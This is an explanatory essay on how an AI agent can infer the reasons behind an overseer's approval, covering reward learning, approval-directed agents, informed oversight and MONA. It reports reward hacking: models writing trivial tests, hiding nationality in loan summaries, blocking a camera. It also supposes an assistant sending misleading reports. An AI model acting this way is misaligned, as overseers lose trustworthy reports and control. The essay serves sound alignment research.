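# What an agent can infer about the reasons behind approval and disapproval

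## The problem: a verdict without its reasons

Many machine-learning systems take their goals from human judgement instead of from a formula that a programmer wrote. A programmer can define winning for a chess engine, but nobody has a comparable formula for a helpful answer or a tactful email. Developers therefore have a person judge whether what the system did was good or bad. That person, or a second system that stands in for her, is the *overseer*, and the system that learns from her approval is the *agent*. A *verdict* is a single judgement of approval or disapproval, given as a yes, a no or a number, without an explanation.

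A verdict is quick to give and easy to store, but it leaves out the reasons behind it. An overseer who rejects a draft email may object to its tone or to its recipient, and she says "no" in either case. The next draft will keep some features of the rejected one and change others, and the agent has to guess which of them matter to her.

### An assistant that drafts messages

A small example makes the guess precise. An assistant drafts messages for a firm, and each message has or lacks three features:

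- P: it contains a client's private data.
- E: it goes outside the firm.
- L: it is longer than a page.

The overseer's rule consists of one or more of these features. She disapproves of a message when it has every feature in her rule, and otherwise she approves. There are seven possible rules: P, E, L, PE, PL, EL and PEL. Under L, she disapproves of any message longer than a page. Under PEL, she disapproves only of long messages that carry client data out of the firm. The agent starts by giving each rule a probability of one in seven. Her actual rule is PE, so she objects to private data leaving the firm, regardless of the message's length.

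Every message so far happens to have had either all three features or none of them. The overseer rejected all the long client reports to outsiders and approved all the short internal notes with nothing private in them. P, E and L are therefore *confounded features*, meaning that they always occur together in the data, so we can't tell from her verdicts which one mattered. A *separating case* has some of the confounded features but not others, so that rival reasons predict different verdicts. A two-line note to an outside accountant with a client's tax number in it would be a separating case, because the overseer would reject it under rule PE and approve it under rule L.

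### Reasons and rationales

Philosophers commonly describe a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. This phrase is ambiguous, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) shows. A tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, and that is a reason for a finance minister to introduce one. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The health benefit would still count in favour of the tax, but it would have played no part in her decision.

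An agent that learns from an overseer is trying to infer what influenced her verdict, whether or not it should have. So a *reason* here is a feature of the case that counted for or against it in her verdict. If she fails to notice that a message contains an account number, the number may well be a good reason to reject the message, but it was not one of her reasons.

Reasons also need to be combined. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. Two people can agree on both points and still disagree about whether to tell the joke. The overseer's *rationale* is all her reasons together with the way they combine into a verdict.

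Dietrich and List (2017) formalize this idea in *What Matters and How it Matters*. Their representation was designed for moral theories but fits other sources of verdicts equally well. It has two parts: a function that picks out the properties that matter in each situation, and a relation that compares sets of properties by weight. An option is permissible when its set of relevant properties outweighs or ties with that of every available alternative. For the overseer of the messages, P and E matter and L does not. Every other set outweighs {P, E}, while {P}, {E} and the empty set all tie. Client data thus counts against a message only if the message also leaves the firm. Dietrich and List call a theory holistic when the force of one property can depend in this way on which others are present.

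A list of reasons is of limited use to an agent without an account of how they combine. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) shows this experimentally. It studies methods that use a language model to compress a large set of human choices between AI answers into a short list of principles. The experiment held the list fixed and varied only the procedure that turned it into verdicts. A language model that read the whole list agreed with a plain majority vote among the principles on 73 per cent of pairs, where chance agreement would be about 50 per cent. Filtering and rewriting the principles raised agreement to 78 per cent, so poor principles explain some of the disagreement. The rest seems to come from the part of the rationale that the list leaves out, which is how the principles combine.

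### Reward functions and feedback models

Engineers seldom try to write down a rationale. They model what the overseer wants with a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each step of behaviour. In the version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work with, a step consists of the situation *s* that the agent is in, the action *a* that it takes and the situation *s′* that follows, and the function assigns a real number R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) to each such triple. Over a longer stretch of behaviour the numbers add up, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less:

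G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Drafting a message takes a single step, so a reward function for this task assigns one number to each message. A reward function that suits the overseer gives −1 to any message with both P and E, and 0 to all other messages.

The choice of −1 is arbitrary. With −10 instead, the agent would prefer exactly the same drafts. Skalse and colleagues study this ambiguity in general. Two reward functions can lead to identical expert behaviour, or to identical preferences between courses of action, and then no amount of that kind of data can distinguish them. The reward function is *partially identifiable*, which means that even unlimited data would narrow it down but not to a single answer. Often this does no harm. If all the remaining functions recommend the same behaviour, an agent that only has to behave well can use any of them.

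To get from an overseer's responses to a reward function, the agent has to assume something about how she responds. This assumption is its *feedback model*: how likely she is to give each response, given her rationale. A careful overseer and a distracted one may share a rationale and leave quite different records behind them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single feedback model for almost every kind of response, with a reward function *r* standing in for the rationale. They treat each response *c* as a choice from a set of options C, and suppose that its probability grows exponentially with the reward of the behaviour it stands for:

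P(*c* | *r*, C) = exp(β·*r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β·*r*(*c′*)), where the sum runs over all options *c′* in C.

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. The overseer of the messages makes no slips, so the agent can assume she applies her rule every time.

Kinds of feedback differ in the options the overseer chooses from and the behaviour each option stands for. In a *comparison*, she picks the better of two behaviours, both of which the agent can see. In a *correction*, she improves the agent's behaviour, for example by pushing a robot's arm onto a different path, and the options are all the pushes she could have given. In a *demonstration*, she does the task herself, and the agent assumes that she chose her way of doing it from all the ways open to her. In an *explanation*, she gives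 a reason for the verdict, usually in words, so the agent needs some way to link words to behaviour. Jeon and colleagues treat an instruction such as "Avoid the rug" as standing for all the routes that stay off the rug.

A bare verdict is harder to fit into the scheme than any of these, though it looks simpler, because it is unclear what a person chooses by saying "no". Jeon and colleagues point to studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore treat approval as a choice of what the robot did, and disapproval as a choice of what the person had expected it to do. The robot may never have seen that expected behaviour, so it may be unable to infer from a "no" what the person would have preferred, let alone why.

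### Two ways to learn a reward function

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour scores well. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well, while imitation learning copies behaviour without inferring a reward function. In an early treatment, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that many reward functions fit any observed behaviour, including one that gives zero to everything. They chose among the candidates with a rule of thumb, favouring functions under which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by as much as possible.

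*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is a standard way to fit large language models to people's wishes. People see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that people generally find this easier than writing a good answer themselves. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer *y*₁ to *y*₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)))), which is the formula above with two options and β = 1. Finally, the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language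 model to people's choices directly. Both methods learn from people's choices, and Clifford and colleagues stress that none of these choices comes with its rationale.

### Three things an agent might recover

An agent might try to predict the verdict on the next case, find a reward function that reproduces the verdicts, or identify the reasons behind them. Each aim is more ambitious than the one before, and achieving one does not guarantee achieving the next.

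Some verdicts are easy to predict but don't fit any reward function that gives each option a fixed score. Dietrich and List take an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which it is greedy to take the biggest piece of cake at a dinner party. When there is a big, a medium and a small piece on the plate, a guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, the guest may take only the small one, because the medium piece is now the biggest. A child can learn this rule and predict the verdict for any plate. But no fixed scores can produce these verdicts if the permissible pieces are the ones with the highest score on the plate. The medium and small pieces would need equal scores when all three are there, but the small piece would need a higher score than the medium one when the big piece is gone.

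A reward function can fit these verdicts if it scores each piece together with the plate, giving −1 to whichever piece is the biggest on offer and 0 to the others. Dietrich and List warn that if an option's description includes its entire situation, so that no option ever appears twice, some ranking will fit any set of verdicts, but it will be no more than a list of them. The cake example therefore shows that a reward function can fail because of what its input leaves out, not that some verdicts are beyond every reward function. An agent that simply predicts verdicts, and sees the whole plate, gets every one right. Jeon and colleagues note that some methods for learning from comparisons directly produce behaviour that agrees with those comparisons, without ever forming a reward function.

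For a reward function without the rationale, take the messages again. The function that gives −1 to messages with both P and E matches the overseer on all eight possible messages. It would match a differently minded colleague just as well. The overseer sees nothing wrong with private data inside the firm, or with outside messages that contain none. Her colleague counts each of the two features as a fault, tolerates one fault per message and objects at two. The same features move both of them, and the verdicts are the same, but the features combine differently. Add a new fault, such as an insulting tone, and they diverge: the colleague rejects a rude internal note that contains client data, and the overseer, going by her rule, lets it pass. (The seven rules keep this complication out of the example by fixing how features combine, so that only the choice of features is in doubt.)

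Some rationales agree on every possible case, so verdicts alone can never decide between them. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that his favourite versions of three rival moral theories recommend essentially the same acts, and compared them to climbers on different sides of one mountain. Dietrich and List are not committed to Parfit's example, but they accept the general point that one body of verdicts will often have several rationales behind it. Philosophers dispute whether much is at stake in choosing between rationales that always agree in their verdicts. Dietrich and List think there is, at least for anyone who attaches importance to reasons.

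A language model that judges other models' answers can reach the correct verdict and still miss the overseer's reasons for it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, took expert comparisons of AI answers, split the experts' written justifications into separate points, and counted how many a model listed when it judged the same pair. One prompt asked for ads for something named Tips, on the theme of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100. The experts preferred answer B. They faulted answer A for omitting the name, using hashtags and running past 100 characters, and they faulted B for dropping the "in advance" idea. Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. Of the experts' four points, o3 listed three and o3-mini listed none. Instead, o3-mini listed B's emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which said the ads were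 under 100 characters. That list would apply equally well to an answer with the same heading but ads three times too long.

Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts' choices about equally often, but o3-mini's score for matching their reasons was almost 50 per cent lower. Even the best of the 19 models scored only around 0.4, where 1 would mean recovering every point. Scores were low partly because each model could list only a fixed number of reasons and got no credit for a sound reason that the experts had not written down. But these limits applied to both OpenAI models, so they do not explain the gap between them. A more serious worry is that the reasons a model lists may not be the ones that produced its choice.

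The assistant that drafts messages is in a similar position. A reward function that gives −1 to anything longer than a page can match every verdict in its record and still be quite wrong about the overseer's rule. All seven rules fit the record equally well. Now the assistant has to decide about a long internal memo that quotes a client's private data. The overseer would disapprove of the memo under rules P, L and PL, but not under the other four. How much can the assistant learn about her rule from further verdicts, and how much more would it learn if she compared two drafts, corrected one, wrote one herself or told it what was wrong?

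## Does the agent need the reasons, or only the next verdict?

The assistant must decide whether to send a long internal memo or hold it back. To choose well, it has to know what the overseer would say about the memo, but it may not need to know why. Good forecasts of her verdicts might be enough, and a developer who needs only forecasts can collect simpler feedback than one who wants the reasons.

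### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, described an agent that chooses actions using only forecasts of its overseer's approval. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, the agent estimates the rating its overseer would give each available action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. No part of this procedure represents her reasons. She also rates very few actions in practice, because the agent mostly relies on predicted ratings. One overseer can therefore supervise many agents, and an agent can predict the rating she would give after hours of thought, even for a decision it makes in a fraction of a second.

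The agent acts only on what looks good to both it and its overseer, so the weaker judge of the two limits how well it performs. At chess it would play the moves that she thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. To address this, Christiano proposes giving the hypothetical overseer more time, computers and assistants, or having her rate the small steps of the agent's search instead of the final move.

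Christiano expects errors in an approval-directed agent to be mild. If developers give a capable agent a slightly wrong goal, it pursues that goal with all its ability and has a motive to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. If an approval-directed agent has an apathetic overseer who rates actions superficially, the agent becomes slack, and someone soon notices. If the agent is cleverer than expected, it can't put all its cleverness to use.

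This argument is weaker for an agent that searches widely, because a search for the highest predicted rating turns up actions that the overseer overrates as well as actions that are good. Christiano proposes applying approval inside the agent too, so that it takes each step of its reasoning because she would approve of that step. She would probably not approve of a search for flaws in her judgement. He calls the result "approval for approved reasons". But the forecasts then have to cover much more, since the agent must predict what she would think of its reasons for acting as well as of the act.

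### Judging a plan now or its reception later

An agent that cares about approval might try to manufacture it. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) compares agent designs by how they handle this problem. An ordinary reinforcement learner predicts its future reward and maximises it, so it can gain by taking over whatever hands out the reward, which researchers call *wireheading*. One solution is to score plans with the agent's current reward function, so that a plan to rewrite that function scores badly.

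That leaves what Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading. If the function measures how much a person likes the plan, the agent can still gain by manipulating the person. An approval-directed agent avoids this by replacing the function with the person's judgement. It picks each action by how much approval that action would get, and does not plan ahead to get approval in general.

Suppose the assistant has leaked a client's data and could write a reassuring but misleading report that would win the overseer's approval tomorrow. An assistant that maximises tomorrow's approval has an incentive to write it. If the assistant instead predicts what she would say today about the whole plan, it won't write the report, because she would object to being misled.

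Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2026 that people already work this way when they act out of pride. He is sceptical of the training methods that Christiano proposed for building approval-directed agents, but he thinks the underlying idea is worth rescuing. For example, a man who is proud of his honesty might admire a friend who prizes it. He could win the friend's praise by faking honesty. But when he considers doing so, he imagines the friend being appalled and drops the plan, even if he is sure that nobody would find out. Byrnes traces this to a hypothesised part of the brain's innate reward system that makes imagined approval feel good.

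The example makes it plausible that a generally intelligent mind can consult an imagined judge, but it doesn't make the judge reliable, since people who take pride in their honesty sometimes lie anyway. Byrnes also raises two problems and says he does not know whether either has a solution. First, no human could inspect the billions of plans that an AI would consider, so the AI needs a learned stand-in for its overseer, and the stand-in may diverge from the real person. Second, the stand-in may lack the knowledge to judge a plan. If an agent inventing a new technology considers an experiment in terms that no present-day human understands, an imitation of a present-day human can't usefully evaluate it.

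His example also depends on a belief about the friend's reasons, which Christiano's procedure leaves out. The friend has never commented on this particular trick, so the man can predict the reaction only because he believes that the friend cares about honesty.

### Forecasts for unfamiliar cases

The messages show how much a forecast depends on guesses about reasons. The overseer's actual rule is PE, but seven rules fit the assistant's record, each with a probability of one in seven. For any new message, the assistant can count the rules under which she would disapprove and forecast the more probable verdict.

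| Features of the message | Rules under which she disapproves | Forecast | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 of 7 | approve | approve |
| P, E or L alone | 1 of 7 | approve | approve |
| P and L | 3 of 7 | approve | approve |
| E and L | 3 of 7 | approve | approve |
| P and E | 3 of 7 | approve | **disapprove** |
| P, E and L | 7 of 7 | disapprove | disapprove |

The forecast is right for seven of the eight kinds of message. It is wrong only about the short note that takes a client's data out of the firm, which is what she objects to.

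The assistant didn't have to settle on a rule to make these forecasts, so in that sense Christiano is right that it can do without her reasons. But it did need a list of candidate rules. Even methods that don't state a hypothesis about reasons tend to contain one. Suppose the assistant finds the most similar message in its record and repeats the verdict. If it counts all three features equally, it will reject every message that has at least two of them. That is an implicit rule about what matters to her, and it wrongly rejects the long internal memo.

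More labels do not always rule out a wrong hypothesis. Demski imagines a system that learns what bridge-building is from labelled examples. It could learn the intended concept, or it could learn that "building a bridge" means whatever people labelled as bridge-building for this system. The second hypothesis fits the labels at least as well, because it also fits the labellers' mistakes. Adding negative examples doesn't help, since it fits each new label too. Demski tentatively suggests asking people about made-up worlds that contain bridges but no labellers. These are separating cases, and people can construct them only if they understand well enough what the system has learned.

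The stakes matter as well as the odds. Christiano gives the example of an agent that has to decide whether to drive over a bridge with a 1 per cent chance of collapse. If the overseer, who knows whether the bridge will hold, always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, the agent drives across, because crossing is 99 per cent likely to be best. He recommends ratings that reflect how bad each outcome would be. Suppose, then, that a message she approves of is worth 1, a message she disapproves of costs 10, and holding a message back is worth 0. The expected value of sending the short note with client data to an outsider is

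4/7 × 1 − 3/7 × 10 = −26/7, or about −3.7,

so the assistant holds it back. But it also holds back every other unfamiliar kind of message. Even a message with only one of the features comes out at 6/7 − 10/7 = −4/7. The cautious assistant withholds seven of the eight kinds of message, and the overseer would have approved five of those seven. Caution prevents the leak at the price of most of the assistant's usefulness, and only knowledge of her rule would avoid both losses.

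### Actions that the overseer cannot follow

With the messages, the overseer's verdict is the right answer, and the assistant only has to predict it. Her verdict is a poorer guide when the agent knows things she doesn't. In a 2018 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or she can refuse because she doesn't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

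In an online exchange about how to design rewards, Christiano objected to the obvious safe choice, which is for the overseer to reject any action she doesn't understand. He argued that some actions reliably work although it is very hard to discover why, and that intelligent behaviour may depend on many such regularities. His long-term plan is to give the overseer copies of the AI as assistants, so that she can understand more. That might not help her understand a rejected action until the agent is much more capable, and by then it will have subtler actions to propose. He also doubted that "only approve what you understand" is a usable rule, since any action has some consequences that she understands and many that she doesn't.

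Approving actions based on their results has its own danger. An overseer who rewards a security system whenever she sees no sign of an attack also rewards it for disabling the alarms. Christiano conceded that the same danger can arise even when the overseer never looks at the outcome of the action she is rating, because people often trust an action when similar ones have worked before.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a condition under which the dilemma would disappear. Let U(*y*) be the real value of the agent's output *y* to the overseer, and B(*y*) the rating she gives it. If B(*y*) is an efficient estimate of U(*y*) relative to the agent, then maximising one is equivalent, from the agent's position, to maximising the other. Roughly, the agent must know nothing that would let it predict where her ratings are too generous or too harsh. An overseer who is more intelligent than the agent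 may still fail to meet this condition. For example, she may mistake a copied painting for an original if she has never seen the pictures the agent learned from.

Christiano's objection to having the agent explain itself was that an explanation offered with a proposal will help the overseer see why the action is good, when she may need help seeing why it is bad. Some of what the agent knows also comes from complicated patterns in its training data, which a few hints won't convey. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders tries to give the agent a reason to reveal an action's flaws. The overseer rates each action before reading its explanation, using what she learned from all earlier explanations, and rewards the explanation only for what it newly teaches her. A deceptive action can then get a high rating once, along with a reward for exposing the trick, but it gets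 a low rating whenever the agent tries it again. Saunders points out that this fails for tricks the agent can't explain in a way that carries over to similar cases, and an agent may learn to perform a trick long before it learns to explain it.

Even a perfect forecast of the overseer's verdict can miss what she would object to if she knew more. Suppose a message has a client's data in an attachment that she never opens. An assistant that only predicts her verdict correctly expects her to approve the message, and sends it. If the assistant also knows why she rejects messages, it can predict what she would say if she had opened the attachment, and can warn her.

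### MONA: approval of each step instead of reward for results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a form of approval-direction on trained agents. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it. MONA trains each step only on

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Later rewards have no influence on earlier steps, so training gives the agent no incentive to set up a trick now that pays off later. The target is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent earns a high reward in an undesired way through at least two steps that only work together.

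Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which such tricks pay:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, first writes tests for a programming task and then code that has to pass them. The overseer checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests and higher on good tests that it had never seen.
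- **Loan applications.** The same kind of model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that hid nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances as worrying. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance collapsed, while the MONA model's did not change.
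- **Camera Dropbox.** An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then scores with both. The MONA agent did not.

In the two language-model environments, both methods received the same feedback, so the difference came from cutting the link to later rewards. The overseer's feedback was also quite crude. An agent can therefore behave well without a model of its overseer's reasons if it gets a sensible verdict on every step during training.

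The result depends on where those verdicts come from. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the score of its decision as the approval for the summary. The trick came back, with the trained model using the tone of the summary to pass the nationality to the frozen one. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. The safest arrangement on their list is for her to approve a step only if it would help her finish the task herself. A slightly less strict option is for her to judge how useful the step would be to an agent that carries on from there, which is the kind of approval they used in the main experiments. Delegating to a better forecaster is riskier. Traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict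 a high reward, and she would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. The least strict option is for her to run the whole task in reality and rate the first step by the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA doesn't stop an agent from winning undeserved approval with a single action, such as writing code that contains only the expected test answers. It also rules out good strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first thought was a blunder.

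An overseer can't rate every step of a long training run, so a learned model will often have to predict her approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this with two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability that the agent would block the camera to score twice. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did what it should in only 11.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 99.9 per cent in the original data with exact approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million, and most settings ran only once. The low success rate could therefore come from the learned approval or from the short training. An agent that fails most of the time also has few chances to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval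 is safe.

### A test for when forecasts are enough

Whether an agent can manage with forecasts depends on the decision in front of it. A developer can start by listing the rationales that still fit the record and comparing what they predict. If they all predict the same verdict, the agent can act on it and leave the reasons unresolved. (Theorems on reward learning make this precise for reward functions, by working out which uses tolerate which ambiguities.)

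If the predictions differ, the agent can ask for a verdict before it acts, as long as the overseer is available and the delay does little harm. The agent can learn a lot from one answer. When she rejects the two-line note to the accountant, only rules P, E and PE remain possible. The more probable verdict is now correct for all eight kinds of message, although the assistant still doesn't know which of the three rules is hers. This is partly luck, since the assistant would still misjudge internal messages with client data if her rule were P. Christiano would have the agent occasionally consult the real overseer in high-stakes settings even when its forecast is correct, because it can't tell on its own when its confidence is misplaced.

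The agent needs the reasons when it has to act without asking and the rationales that still fit the evidence imply different verdicts. It also needs them when the overseer would misjudge the action because she lacks information that the agent has. In that case, even an accurate forecast of her verdict reproduces her mistake.

The candidate rules can also all agree and still be wrong, if the list leaves out the rule the overseer actually follows. Suppose the assistant has to send a client's file to an outside lawyer the firm has hired for that client. Rules P, E and PE all predict that the overseer will disapprove. She may well approve, because the lawyer is bound to secrecy, and secrecy isn't a factor in any of the three rules.

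## Modelling how an overseer's reasons become approval

Even when the overseer's rule is on the assistant's list, the assistant can't identify it without some idea of how the rule leads to verdicts. The example has made this easy so far, because the overseer applies her rule every time and nothing else affects her verdict. Real people sometimes praise a bad draft because the last one was worse, or reject a good one because they dislike the person who requested it.

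Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows where the assumption enters:

P(rationale | verdict) ∝ P(verdict | rationale) × P(rationale)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent works out the right-hand side for every candidate rationale and rescales the results to add up to 1. P(rationale) is how probable the agent thought the rationale was before seeing the verdict. P(verdict | rationale) is the feedback model, and two agents with the same record and the same candidates will reach different conclusions if their feedback models differ.

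Suppose an assistant has been sending clients' complete files to outsiders. It then sends an outsider a short note naming one client, and the overseer clicks "approve". She may be rewarding the assistant so that it does the same again, telling it that the note was correct, indicating only that the note was better than usual, or being lenient with a colleague she likes. Researchers have expressed each of these possible reasons as a formula and compared its predictions with what people do.

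### Approval as a reward to be maximised

An experimenter trains a rat by giving it food when it presses the right lever, and psychologists long assumed that people teach children in much the same way. On this model, approval is something the learner wants, and it changes its behaviour to get more. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, write the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* as

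Q(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *f*ₜ + max E[γ*f*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*f*ₜ₊₂ + …]

Here *f* is the teacher's feedback as a number, γ is the discount factor, E is the expected value, and the maximum covers every way the learner could act afterwards. The learner takes the action with the highest value. The formula doesn't include the teacher's rationale, so this learner doesn't use it.

If people taught this way, they would avoid giving praise that a learner could collect without finishing the job. Ho and colleagues designed a task to test whether they do. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. It should walk up two tiles and then right two tiles to a house in the top right corner, keeping off the other four tiles, which are a garden. Suppose a teacher gives +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one. A dog that goes straight home earns 4. But the dog can also go up, up and right,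 cut down through the garden, and step out onto the tile where it began. It earns 3 on the path, loses 2 in the garden and gets 1 for leaving the garden. This loop, called a *positive reward cycle*, gives a net reward of 2 each time the dog repeats it. The assistant could gain reward in the same way by slipping a client's data into a draft, taking it out again and collecting praise for the correction.

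In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each and gave feedback on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). They also judged which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would prefer to nothing, so the researchers could check whether a loop was profitable by each participant's own standards. By that test, 36 of the 39 participants produced at least one profitable loop. The six-step loop through the garden earned 1.20 on average. The labels on the slider made little difference. Among 80 new participants, 36 of the 40 who used purely physical feedback and 35 of the 40 who used purely verbal feedback produced a profitable loop.

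In three more experiments, each with 180 participants, Ho and colleagues had people train learning algorithms live, where they could see a learner exploiting their praise. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward and two treated it as a signal. Learners of every type came to keep to the path, but only the signal readers consistently went into the house, while the maximisers tended to wander back and forth collecting praise. Participants did not cut their praise for the maximisers, and in the first of these experiments they gave slightly more to the algorithms that planned ahead, which are the best at exploiting a reward loop. The maximisers could all learn the task, since they did so from a simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival at the house and punished detours. The same pattern appeared when the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without crossing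 a white carpet.

An agent can avoid the loops by ignoring later rewards, as in MONA. Ho and colleagues point out that this also stops the agent from generalising usefully to future actions.

Ordinary human learning is also hard to explain with the reward model. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) imagine a student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. Allen doesn't care for them at first. After he graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing them because he now likes them. If he had written that way only to earn praise, he would have stopped when the praise ended.

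### Approval as a signal of the correct action

The two algorithms that people could train treat feedback as evidence about what the teacher wants. Let *T* be a candidate for the behaviour she is trying to teach, specifying one action for every situation. After a history *h* of situations, actions and feedback, the learner's belief in *T* is

P(*T* | *h*) ∝ P(*T*) × ∏ P(*f*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *T*)

where ∏ means that the learner multiplies together one factor for each piece of feedback. In Ho and colleagues' version each factor depends only on whether the action matches *T*:

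- if it matches, P(*f*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*kf*))
- if it does not, P(*f*) = 1/(1 + exp(*kf*))

The number *k* measures how consistently the teacher praises correct actions and punishes incorrect ones. Ho and colleagues set it to 2, which makes full-strength praise (*f* = 1) about 7.4 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one, and half-strength praise about 2.7 times as likely. No feedback (*f* = 0) is equally likely after either, so the learner learns nothing from it. The dog no longer gains anything by going in circles, because praise for the same step only confirms what it already believes.

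This likelihood also makes the assistant more cautious about ruling things out. When the overseer rejected the two-line note to the accountant, only rules P, E and PE survived, because she never makes slips. If the assistant uses the formula above and treats her rejection as full-strength, those three rules have a combined probability of

3 × 7.4 / (3 × 7.4 + 4 × 1) = 0.85,

and the other four rules share the remaining 0.15.

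*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on how people think about punishment. People expected a harmless punishment that carries a message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations preferred it. They also looked for the message in a punishment, and expected someone to learn more from it when the message was easy to work out. These results are hard to explain if punishment is simply an incentive, since a harmless punishment gives the wrongdoer little to avoid. However, they largely concern what people expect to work, which is weaker evidence about what does work.

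The signal model does not describe how many of the people in Ho and colleagues' first experiment taught. A cluster of 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, but another 16 praised the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. Their praise meant something like "you are allowed to be here", so a dog that took it to mean "that was the right move" would draw the wrong conclusion. This made their feedback less useful for finding the best action, but it arguably revealed more about their reasons, because it singled out the garden as the thing they objected to.

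The model also infers the correct action, and it infers reasons only if the candidates for *T* incorporate them. One of Ho and colleagues' signal readers considered all 2,592 ways of assigning an action to each tile. The second assumed that the teacher valued each tile at +1, 0 or −1 and considered only the 398 behaviours that would make sense for such a teacher, so it was in effect guessing at her reasons. In the first live experiment, people had more success with the reader that considered every assignment. The second initially concluded that the path tiles were good in themselves, and people had to teach it that only the house was.

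Finally, when a task has only one step, the reward and signal models both predict that the learner repeats whatever earned praise. Nobody could tell from a single draft whether the assistant was seeking approval or reading it as a signal. The two models' predictions differ only when one action can set up another.

### Approval relative to the learner's usual behaviour

In the signal model, the correct action doesn't depend on how the learner has been behaving, so a teacher who follows the model should praise the hundredth correct step as warmly as the first. But when Ho and colleagues' participants trained a dog whose behaviour improved on a fixed schedule, they praised it less as it got better. After two perfect days the garden loop was still worth 0.67, but in a longer version with seven perfect days it was worth 0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Perhaps people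 were judging the dog against its past performance or were just getting tired.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, separated these explanations. They introduced the idea of modelling approval with the *advantage function*:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Q now measures how well things go by the teacher's standards if the learner takes action *a* and then carries on as usual. V measures how well they go if the learner just carries on as usual. The advantage is the difference this one action makes.

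For example, suppose the overseer cares about how much private data leaves the firm. A complete file sent to an outsider is worth 0 to her, a note with one client's name 6, and a note with nothing private 10. If the assistant almost always sends complete files, the note with one name has an advantage of 6 − 0 = +6, and she approves. If the assistant usually sends nothing private, the same note has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4, and she disapproves. If the assistant makes a habit of sending notes with one name, the advantage becomes 6 − 6 = 0, and she stops commenting.

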